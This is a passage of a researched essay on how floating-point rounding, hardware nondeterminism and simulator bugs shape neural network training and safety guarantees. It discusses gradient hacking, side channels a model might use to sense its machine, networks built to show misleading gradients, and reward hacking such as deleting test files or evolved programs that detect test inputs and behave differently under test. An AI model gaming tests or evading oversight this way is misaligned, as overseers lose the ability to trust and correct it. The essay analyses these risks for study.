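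He tested the networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and on chess positions, where the network had to predict which side a strong chess program judged to be winning. Each pair of figures below gives the network's accuracy as he ran it, then its accuracy after he collapsed all the layers into the single linear layer that would be equivalent in exact arithmetic.

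| Step between layers | Derivative in the backward pass | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82.0% / 82.0% | 41.1% / 41.0% | 76.0% / 76.0% |
| Add 64, subtract 64 | 1 | 82.7% / 82.0% | 43.6% / 32.8% | 75.4% / 75.8% |
| 500 multiplications | Tabulated slope | 97.3% / 39.2% | 53.6% / 30.6% | 78.9% / 58.2% |
| Leaky ReLU, an ordinary activation function | Exact slope | 99.4% | 73.1% | 78.2% |

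With the tabulated slope, backpropagation raised accuracy on MNIST from 82% to 97%, using only rounding errors as the nonlinear step. On chess, the network slightly outperformed the one with an ordinary activation function. So backpropagation can reward the use of rounding if someone deliberately declares rounding as an operation and works out its derivative, which took Murphy some effort.

The two rounding steps differ in shape as well as in the derivative Murphy gave them, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the derivative. Adding and subtracting 64 makes a fine, nearly straight staircase that might be of little use under any training method. The drop from 97.3% to 39.2% also overstates how much the zigzag contributed, since Murphy notes that the exact linear version is a poor approximation to the function the network used. The better comparison is with the network that had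 no step between its layers.

Surprisingly, the CIFAR-10 network did slightly better with the step of adding and subtracting 64 than without it, even though backpropagation treated the step as if it did nothing. When Murphy removed the rounding from the trained network, accuracy fell by almost 11 points. A likely explanation is that later layers trained on the rounded values from earlier layers, so they could learn to use the steps even though the earlier layers had no gradient for shaping them. The same thing could have happened if Foerster had applied backpropagation in the underflow range. But the gain from rounding was only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and less than one point on MNIST, and accuracy on chess fell slightly, so most of the 11-point loss reflects dependence on the rounding rather than a benefit from it.

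### Rounding in the gradient itself

Computers also round during the backward pass, so the gradient depends on floating-point arithmetic too. This can matter even in ordinary networks. ReLU has a corner at zero, where the slope could reasonably be any number from 0 to 1. Most software libraries use 0. In exact arithmetic the choice should not affect training, because a network with random starting weights has zero probability of ever landing exactly on the corner.

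Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, tested whether the slope assigned to ReLU at zero affects training. They trained two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, but set that slope to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The weights stayed identical until the 65th update, when a value inside the network came out as exactly zero and the copies abruptly diverged. The divergence disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic.

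They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a smaller network and checked whether the choice of slope changed the gradient for any batch of MNIST digits. It did for every set of weights in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40% of them in 32-bit arithmetic and for none in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic the choice affected only about two batches in a million, but for those batches the typical change was 25 times the size of the original gradient. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, test accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher with a slope of 0 than with a slope of 1, based on two runs. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, greatly reduced such effects.

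Rounding can therefore change the course of training even if no one specified it as an operation. This does not mean that training rewards the network for using rounding, since the gradient does not push the weights towards the corner for the benefit of landing there. However, a developer who tries several slopes at the corner and keeps the one with the best accuracy does select for a numerical effect that would not exist in exact arithmetic. Bertoin and colleagues recommend caution about such hidden settings and note that developers could also tune them to their advantage.

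*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point network can produce almost any chosen outputs while automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation, returns almost any chosen gradients. For example, the gradients could be zero for every input even though the outputs vary. Seven layers are enough with common activation functions and number formats of 16 bits or more.

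The proof joins two networks side by side and adds their outputs. The first network produces the desired outputs, but its weights shrink the gradient at each layer until it underflows to zero, while added constants keep the outputs intact. The second network always outputs zero, but its backward pass produces the desired gradient. This would be impossible in exact arithmetic, because a function has at most one derivative at any point. With rounding, two programs that compute the same function can have different gradients, depending on the order and form of their operations.

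The theorem concerns gradients with respect to a network's inputs, while training uses gradients with respect to its weights. Its construction also includes a detector for every possible input, which would make the network impractically large for images or sentences. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that training produces such networks. But it does show that a correct chain rule applied to a correct program can give a gradient that does not reflect what the program computes. Park and colleagues mention that someone might deliberately use such a network to hide information from attackers who rely on gradients. It could also mislead a safety researcher who uses input gradients to see which parts of an input matter to a model.

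### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Rounding also affects mathematical guarantees about networks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network, most often robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input will change the network's answer. Most verifiers prove this for an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic and so computes a slightly different function, for which the proof may not hold.

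A verifier's claims of robustness can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took an already trained network and efficiently searched for inputs that disproved such claims. In these cases, the verifier's margin of safety is too small to cover the rounding error. The deployed network behaves almost exactly like the idealised one, but the small difference changes its answer for some inputs close to a boundary between two classes.

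People can also construct networks in which the discrepancy is large. Jia and Rinard built some that led a verifier to wrong conclusions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a deployed network can behave in ways unrelated to what a verifier proved about the idealised version. All the verifiers they tested failed on networks designed to behave this way. The underlying problem is that a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between machines and sometimes between runs.

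Verifiers can account for rounding, though they may certify fewer inputs as a result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a check that uses two limits. One is on how fast the idealised network's output can change as its input changes, and the other is on how far rounding could move the output for any input within the certified distance. The check rejected every input for which the researchers had shown the original certificate to be false, and it certified almost as many inputs as before on all the models they tested except those for CIFAR-10. But it assumes standard floating-point rules. Szász and colleagues argue that verification is computationally much harder when it must cover an environment where the order of operations varies, and they knew of no verifier that did so.

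A deliberately constructed network shows that a guarantee has a gap, which is enough to worry anyone who receives a network from a supplier they do not trust. But it does not show that training would produce a network that exploits the gap. That would happen only if the score improved as the deployed network diverged from the idealised one, and if the training method responded to that improvement.

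Foerster's and Murphy's networks meet both conditions, although neither experimenter was trying to fool a verifier. A verifier that assumed real numbers would wrongly treat Foerster's trained network as a linear function. Murphy's zigzag network was 97.3% accurate on MNIST, but its idealised version was only 39.2% accurate, so a proof about the idealised version would establish very little about the actual network. Training created these gaps, but only after a person had made the rounding errors large enough to be useful and chosen a training method that could respond to them.

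Murphy trained plain linear networks by ordinary backpropagation, with 16-bit rounding in the forward pass. A usable nonlinearity could have helped these networks a lot. Collapsing them into a single layer changed their accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Murphy took these differences as a hint that deep networks may use rounding internally, but the differences are too small to show that his networks benefited from it.

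## Whether a computation can sense or affect the machine it runs on

Foerster's and Murphy's networks used rounding without learning anything about the particular computers they ran on. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have asked whether a program could detect or influence the machine it runs on. Their answers depend on how faithfully real computers carry out calculations, and engineers have since collected a good deal of data on this.

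### The evolved radio as a warning

Layzell's radio entered the alignment literature in 2014, when Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein cited it in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical research agenda and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in his book *Superintelligence*. Soares and Fallenstein made much the same point as Bird and Layzell, that a search in a simulation would not have found the radio. Bostrom used the case to argue that software that searches for solutions may find ones its users never considered, even if they think of the software as a mere tool.

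Bostrom presents the radio as a successful solution, although the circuits had failed to oscillate stably. If anything, this makes the example more relevant to training, because the search found circuits that scored well without doing the task. But his warning is based on candidates scored on real hardware, and a radio wave may have no way to affect the score of a calculation on a digital computer.

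### Why information gets out more easily than in

*Side-channels*, a post from December 2022 or earlier, argues that an outsider has far more ways to observe or interfere with a computation than a program has to sense its surroundings. It is nearly impossible to block every channel through which information leaks out, and an outsider can also interfere by any physical means, such as attaching electrodes to the memory. But if a machine correctly computes a deterministic function, the same input gives the same output whatever the temperature, the location or the other programs running nearby. For someone who knows the input, the output therefore provides no further information about the surroundings.

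Research on hardware leakage supports the outward half of this argument. Schneier's *Side Channels Are Common* describes work showing that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from computation, and that the signal survives the compression used in internet calls. In work quoted in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "side-channel attacks"*, researchers inferred the topic of a user's conversation with open-source language model systems with over 90% precision. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI accelerator built into Intel processors. The accelerator powers down when idle and takes time to wake, and the resulting delays revealed, with 81% accuracy for one language-type network, whether a given input had been in the network's training data. In all these cases, people built the receiver and worked out how to read the signal, and the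 program did not contribute. The studies show that outward channels exist on the hardware that runs AI, but they provide no evidence that a trained system has used one.

The post sets two conditions for the inward half. The machine must run the program deterministically, with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or random numbers. The inputs must also reveal nothing about our world, meaning they would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different minds. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this second condition. A simulator of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws comes close, and would be more useful for engineering.

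Text from the web fails the second condition because it describes processors, data centres and the people who run them. A language model trained on it can learn that such things exist without a side channel. Determinism can therefore only prevent the model from learning narrower facts, such as which machine is running it and what is happening around that machine now.

Closing the inward channel also makes the outward one harder to use. A program can still warm the chip, but if nothing outside affects its calculation, it gets no information about what the warming did. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar premise, that no action has had a visible effect outside the calculation.

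### What rounding gives away

One reader of *Side-channels* objected that deterministic code can still reveal the design of the processor. Suppose a function adds up a list by splitting it evenly across eight cores and combining the results. The rounding error in the total depends on how the list was divided, so a program that examined the error could infer something about the hardware. Overflow in integer arithmetic could also reveal whether a machine is 32-bit or 64-bit.

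The post's author replied that binary floating-point numbers are such a natural choice that alien engineers would probably use them too, and guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have denormals. The objector answered that each further design decision, including the size of the exponent, the treatment of infinity and the existence of a negative zero, adds a few bits of information.

A program could use the results of its own arithmetic to learn what type of processor it runs on, which might help it guess at known flaws. But every machine that follows the same rounding rule gives the same result, so the result carries no information about the machine's surroundings, such as whether anybody is in the room. A model trained on web text could probably guess the processor type anyway.

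### Other users' requests as an undeclared input

A commenter on *Side-channels*, v redex, doubted that determinism was achievable, since any practical AI needs massive parallelism. The author replied that parallel programs can be deterministic if every step waits for the inputs it needs, regardless of which processor finishes first. Blockchains already run programs this way, because thousands of computers must agree on the result. The author also claimed that a laboratory could make machine learning deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed.

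The commenter found the argument somewhat circular, because information can only get in through nondeterminism, so forbidding all nondeterminism obviously keeps information out. But a single overlooked source of nondeterminism might serve as a crude clock and reopen a whole class of attacks. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how often real systems fail to exclude all nondeterminism.

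Language models on shared servers often give different outputs for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and graphics processors (GPUs) split each list into blocks and add them in parallel. Many engineers attributed the resulting variation to chance differences in which core finished first and so had its block added first.

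The AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected that explanation in September 2025. Its researchers pointed out that a typical forward pass contains no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first (Willison, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The main cause is that the number of requests on the server varies from moment to moment. Servers process requests in batches for efficiency, and the program that adds up the numbers divides its work differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. Servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

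The calculation for a whole batch may be deterministic, but each request in it has an undeclared input, the size of the batch. According to the extracts in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a request's output depends on other users' requests only through this size, not through their content. Batch size is therefore an inward side channel that carries a small amount of information about how busy the server is.

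The hardware a language model runs on can also affect its output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models' answers varied even though they always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of picking one at random. A tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the texts then diverge because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. The variation almost disappeared when the models used 32-bit numbers.

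Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by fixing the order of additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested this on a model with eight billion parameters, running each test 50 times. In the ordinary mode, a single prompt gave three or four different outputs as the batch size changed, and one test with a shared long text gave as many as 18. In the deterministic mode, every test gave one output, with an average slowdown of about 34%. In Thinking Machines Lab's post, a workload that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

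These overheads count against the claim that determinism would take almost no extra time or computation, at least for models that serve many users. Determinism is easier to achieve when training on a fixed collection of text, because the batch size usually stays constant and the additions happen in the same order each time (vLLM, 2025). One exception is a common program for the backward pass, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. A version that avoids this needs 40% more arithmetic.

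In principle, a network could infer the batch size by calculating the same quantity in two ways and amplifying the difference in rounding. None of the studies reports a network that does this. Ordinary training also doesn't reward this ability, because the batch size stays the same and doesn't help predict the next word.

### Faulty chips

Another objection to *Side-channels* was that cosmic rays, processor design flaws and overheating cause hardware errors. The author conceded that error correction is never perfect but argued that these errors are too small a channel to matter. Memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about one to three million device-hours, which gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the entire run. The author added that any bits a program did receive would be "about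 as random as they come".

Later training runs show higher fault rates, because parts other than memory also fail. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong answer without warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. That is roughly 290 per billion GPU-hours, about 15 to 1,500 times the memory-fault rates in the post, and it counts only the cases Meta noticed. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

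Silent corruption still causes only a small share of failures. It caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a breakdown in which memory accounted for 17% of failures, and reports that about one in 1,000 of Meta's machines suffered silent corruption. When a failure halts the run, a wrong number is less likely to enter the calculation unnoticed.

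Ma and colleagues paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests with a healthy one. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines then produced exactly the same results. This is good evidence that deterministic training is possible, and it let the researchers attribute every difference to faulty hardware. Three of the 15 failed machines showed no errors in the first experiment, while the worst got about 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Some errors were more than 100 times the correct value, but the error in the gradient at a single training step never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size.

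Over many steps, the faulty machines' weights drifted away from those of their healthy partners, although the loss stayed similar. On some machines the loss jumped during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), and in a few cases this ruined the model. A fault can also spread, because thousands of processors share their updates. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites ByteDance's warning that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine in the run.

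These errors are less random than those caused by cosmic rays. Ma and colleagues explain that many defects appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use. Two of their machines made most of their errors in the first few steps, probably because startup put a heavier load on the system. A faulty chip's errors can therefore carry information about its temperature and workload into a calculation, much as temperature affected Thompson's circuits. The program influences both temperature and workload, so it could in principle affect how often the chip makes errors.

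Training would have great difficulty turning this into a sense of temperature. The fault affects one machine among thousands, operators remove machines that fail their tests, and backpropagation calculates derivatives as if the hardware worked correctly. The error rate is a good reason to check the hardware, but weak evidence that a network could learn to read the faults.

### Hacking the training software

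A system that could influence its machine might use that influence to control its own training. Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* gives that name to an inner optimizer's attempts to steer how gradient descent changes it. For example, the optimizer might make the whole network perform badly whenever its objective changed, so that training would leave the objective alone.

The AI safety company Conjecture doubts that such tricks would work. Its *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* points out that gradient descent updates each parameter using only the immediate slope of the loss. Higher loss further on does not affect the update, and once the loss has risen, later updates reverse the damage.

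Some contributors to alignment forums have suggested that a flaw in the training software would offer an easier route. An inner optimizer that found a leak revealing the expected answer could copy that answer and bring the loss close to zero. In a language model, the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the right token and 0 for the others), so near-perfect predictions leave almost no gradient. The weights would nearly stop changing, and the optimizer's objective would survive. The optimizer would need to detect that it was in training and find the flaw, probably within a single forward pass, because it normally has nowhere to store information between passes.

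Sceptics replied that a simple training script gives a network few ways to sense or affect the machine. The network is a fixed series of operations on arrays of numbers, and few people expect any combination of numbers to give it access to the rest of the computer's memory. Large companies also pass a model's outputs through complicated logging and analysis software, which is a more plausible weak point. But a system that attacked this software would do so through its declared outputs.

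Another objection was that a system in control of the computer would not need to manipulate gradients, since it could falsify the training records instead. The reply was that reading a leaked answer may take far less skill than seizing a machine unnoticed. That seems right, but it makes the leak the important part of the explanation and the inner optimizer almost unnecessary. In ordinary text training, the array that the network processes already contains the next word, and a mask hides it. If a programmer's mistake in the mask exposed that word, backpropagation would quickly train the network to read it, without any hacking, planning or knowledge of computers, because the faulty mask would be part of the declared calculation.

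Some tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, have no stored answer to copy, but a program can still score well by tampering with the tests. In 2013, researchers who used an evolutionary search to repair software reported variants that deleted key test files, after which every later variant scored perfectly until someone restored the files. That search ran real programs and kept whatever scored well. No comparable case exists of a network acting outside its own array calculations during training.

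### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning exposes language models to numerical differences much more than ordinary text training does. Developers usually run the same weights in two programs. The sampler generates answers quickly, and the trainer recalculates the probability of each token in those answers and computes the gradient. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities to differences in code, order of addition and precision. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the programs may round at different points in the calculation.

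The disagreement matters because policy gradient is derived for answers sampled from the same probabilities it differentiates. Suppose the trainer gives outputs A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampler actually produces A 60% of the time. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If both outputs earn a score of 1, the average update should be zero. Instead it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which makes A more likely even though it scored no better than B. If both earn −1, the average update is −0.1, which makes A less likely and moves the trainer's probabilities further from the sampler's.

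*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this unwanted part of the update the drift. Developers commonly subtract the average score for each question, but this does not remove the drift, because the model's expected score partway through an answer is usually above or below that average. In their experiments, a small model learned arithmetic puzzles from a sampler that used 8-bit numbers. Its test accuracy was 26.4% without a correction and 46.5% when they subtracted the drift, the same as with a closely matched sampler.

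The sampler and the trainer agree closely on most tokens, but the exceptions can be large. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer about 0.01, while the average difference for the other tokens was around 0.001. It reports that a few such tokens, or even one, often set off a collapse, because the model continues its answer from a word to which the trainer gives very little probability.

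*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer harms training. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit, and compares it with a standard sampler. In a run with a 30-billion-parameter model, training reward with the standard sampler peaked at 0.574 and fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. The score on a separate mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with the standard sampler and rose to 0.534 with VeXact. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so it can evidently ruin training on its own. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports a higher reward when the sampler and trainer match, though the run was 2.4 times slower.

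### Whether training steers towards the mismatch

A model exploits rounding differences, rather than just being harmed by them, only if training moves its weights towards larger or more useful differences because these raise the score.

The VeXact study comes closest to making that claim. It says that the optimizer "exploits numerical artifacts" in the trainer, producing updates that look like improvements there but do not carry over to the sampler. To check this, the study measured how the probabilities of past tokens changed after an update. Over the first ten steps, 17.3% moved in the wrong direction, meaning that a token from a good answer became less likely or one from a bad answer more likely. With VeXact, none did. This shows that many updates did not have their intended effect, but not that the weights moved towards the artifacts because of any gain from them. The reward depends on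 the sampler's answers, so a quirk that exists only in the trainer cannot be rewarded.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that the mismatch grew during training and that cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept it small. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the network amplifies rounding errors. Longer answers may account for part of the growth, because the measure adds up the differences over a whole answer and the answers became three to four times longer. Length can't explain all of it, since the answers lengthened at around step 100 but the mismatch didn't rise sharply until around step 300.

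Li, Zhou and Lan found that over shorter runs of 40 steps, the numerical difference stayed at about 2% per token, while the lag between the sampler's old weights and the trainer's newer ones grew. A biased update increases this lag, and the larger lag then biases the next update.

*TRIAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a numerical mismatch could also grow without any reward for it. Suppose the trainer gives a token in a bad answer a lower probability than the sampler does. Training lowers the trainer's probability further, which widens the gap if the sampler's probability doesn't change. In a good answer, training would raise the trainer's probability and narrow the gap. To first order, an update widens the gap whenever the gap (trainer minus sampler, in log-probability) has the same sign as the answer's score relative to the average. In training with 4-bit numbers, gap-widening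 updates from bad answers became more common than those from good answers well before the collapse. The ratio of the two rose from 1.02 to 2.32 in the smaller of two models and from 1.34 to 1.85 in the larger.

In this account, the mismatch is a by-product of updates made for another purpose. The comparisons with matched programs support this, since removing the mismatch raised the reward. Murphy's zigzag network lost much of its accuracy without rounding, but none of these reinforcement-learning studies reports a comparable loss, and none shows a model steering towards the mismatch to gain reward. But the studies mainly covered mathematics and puzzle tasks, and most were designed to find ways to keep training stable, so they could have missed a subtle case.

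Developers can also deliberately train a model to be less numerically sensitive. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studies fine-tuning that widens the margin between a model's leading candidates for the next token, so that a change in batch size reverses their order less often. The developers include this margin in the loss, so backpropagation optimizes it directly. A loss that rewarded narrow margins would presumably make a model more sensitive to its server's load, but a developer would have to choose that loss.

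## Simulator bugs exploited by evolution and reinforcement learning

Training in simulators often steers a model towards numerical errors because they increase its reward. None of the studies of mismatched samplers and trainers showed this. A simulated score depends on calculated physics, not on radio waves in the room. Wherever the calculation departs from real physics, a learner can earn reward for behaviour that would be impossible outside the program.

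*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. In several of them, the search exploited bugs in the simulator. It kept the candidates with the best scores and used no derivatives.

### Free energy from coarse time steps

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, together with the small networks that controlled their joints. Some of the creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

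The cause was Euler's method, which the simulator first used to move time forward. It treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each short step. That works well for slow motion, but in fast motion the true forces change noticeably within a step, and the errors add up.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how such errors create energy. Suppose the spring vibrates at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds. One Euler step changes the position from x to x + hv and the velocity from v to v − hω²x. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values multiplies it by 1 + h²ω² at every step, whereas a real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a spring that vibrates once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, while the energy of one that vibrates ten times a second grows about 50-fold each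 second. A twitching limb is more complicated than a spring, but its error also grows with the speed of the motion, so selection favoured creatures that twitched.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims patched these errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

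Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to an estimate of each body's stability. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps. Robots with only a few cells got a coarse step, and selection reduced the robots to a few cells. In a coarse step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the program checked for a collision, and the program then pushed them out with an upward force. Real ground slows a falling object as it gives way, and returns no more energy than it absorbed. The simulated cells lost no speed on the way down, so the push gave them extra energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

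This case is closer to Thompson's circuits than the swimmers are, because the robots' genes could alter a setting of the program that simulated them, in a way nobody had intended. Cheney's team prevented this by setting a minimum body size, damping contact with the ground and changing how the program calculated the time step.

### A braking force that overflowed

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for a cable system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks the cable, and the software decides how hard to brake the cable's two drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

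The programs braked the aircraft so hard that the force became too large for the simulator's number format. The stored value rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does after 65,535. The simulator therefore calculated zero stress and gave its best scores to programs that would have destroyed the aircraft.

The overflow followed a fixed rule, so the digital abstraction held throughout. The case also shows that a numerical quirk is easier to find when a search can reach it without going through unrewarded steps. Foerster had to place his network in the underflow range himself because the steps leading there were not rewarded. Feldt's programs controlled the braking pressure directly, so a random program that braked hard enough could reach the overflow in one step.

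### Hide-and-seek and Q*bert

Agents trained with policy gradient methods find simulator exploits too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used such a method to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move.

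Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. A person who stands on a box and tries to drag it forward pushes it backward with their feet just as hard. The simulator left out this reaction. The "move" action applied a force to an agent whether or not the agent stood on the ground, and the "grab" action bound the box to the agent, so the two moved together. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box.

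Packt Hub lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. All these exploits worked through the agents' declared actions, so policy gradient could fully reinforce them without differentiating through MuJoCo.

A simple evolution strategy found a bug worth even more points in the Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a network with 1.7 million weights. At each update, they tested 798 random perturbations of the weights, then moved the weights towards a rank-weighted average of the best 50. In one training run, the agent finished the first level and began to hop about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score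 climbed to almost a million points, but the game did not move on to the second level. The previous record was around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why this happens.

Another of their agents repeatedly jumped off the pyramid to lure an enemy to its death. Lehman and colleagues call this a bug as well, because the game fails to count the agent's own death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the agent does lose a life, but earns enough points from the dead enemy to win it back. If they are right, the strategy is ugly but within the rules, and the only flaw is using the score to measure good play.

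The million-point exploit was also unreliable, as 22 of 30 test games with the same weights gave a low score. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so evidently neither found the bug. Three runs per game are too few to show whether selection is more prone to such exploits than policy gradient methods.

### Memorised games in a deterministic emulator

Each of those 30 test games began with a random delay of up to 30 steps, which probably explains the failures. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) mentions Q*bert as a game with bugs that a perfectly timed sequence of actions can trigger. Such timing is possible because the emulator is deterministic. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and the emulator starts every game in the same state.

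*Side-channels* describes determinism as valuable because it keeps information about the surroundings out of a calculation. But determinism also makes a simulated world exactly repeatable, and a learner can exploit that without understanding the game.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which ignores the screen. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. An earlier version, tested under a different protocol, had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games.

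Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each time step, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A plan with 20 changes of action then runs exactly on schedule only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). An agent can correct for a late action only if it watches the screen instead of replaying a memorised list.

They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network trained by backpropagation to predict each action's future reward from the screen. DQN uses derivatives of its own predictions but not of the emulator. The scores below are averages after 50 million frames of play.

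| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score on every game, while DQN hardly changed. These results suggest that DQN, unlike the Brute, mostly had not memorised action sequences, although it could have. Machado and colleagues also reproduce an earlier comparison in which networks evolved in the deterministic emulator did much worse once it became slightly random, while networks evolved with some randomness held up better.

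A random delay at the start of a game is a weaker remedy than sticky actions, because everything after the delay remains predictable and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones removes the predictability, but in Q*bert one wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turned sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but the better of two learning methods stayed ahead.

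A system can also learn to behave differently during a test if the test is predictable. In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, Charles Ofria studied small self-copying programs that competed for computer time. To prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. But copying rates began to rise anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. The programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some mutants still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors there.

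### Adding noise to the simulation

Sticky actions vary one thing that the emulator would otherwise repeat exactly. Robotics researchers had already tried varying everything their simulators modelled imperfectly.

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks to control a simulated Khepera, a wheeled robot under 6 centimetres across (*Noise and The Reality Gap*). They first measured how much the real robot's sensors and motors fluctuated. Then they evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured amount, and double that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. They loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10.

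For avoiding obstacles, the average mark was 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For approaching the lamp, the marks were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The experimenters gave these marks themselves, from a handful of runs, but realistic noise had the highest average on both tasks, and individual controllers help to explain why.

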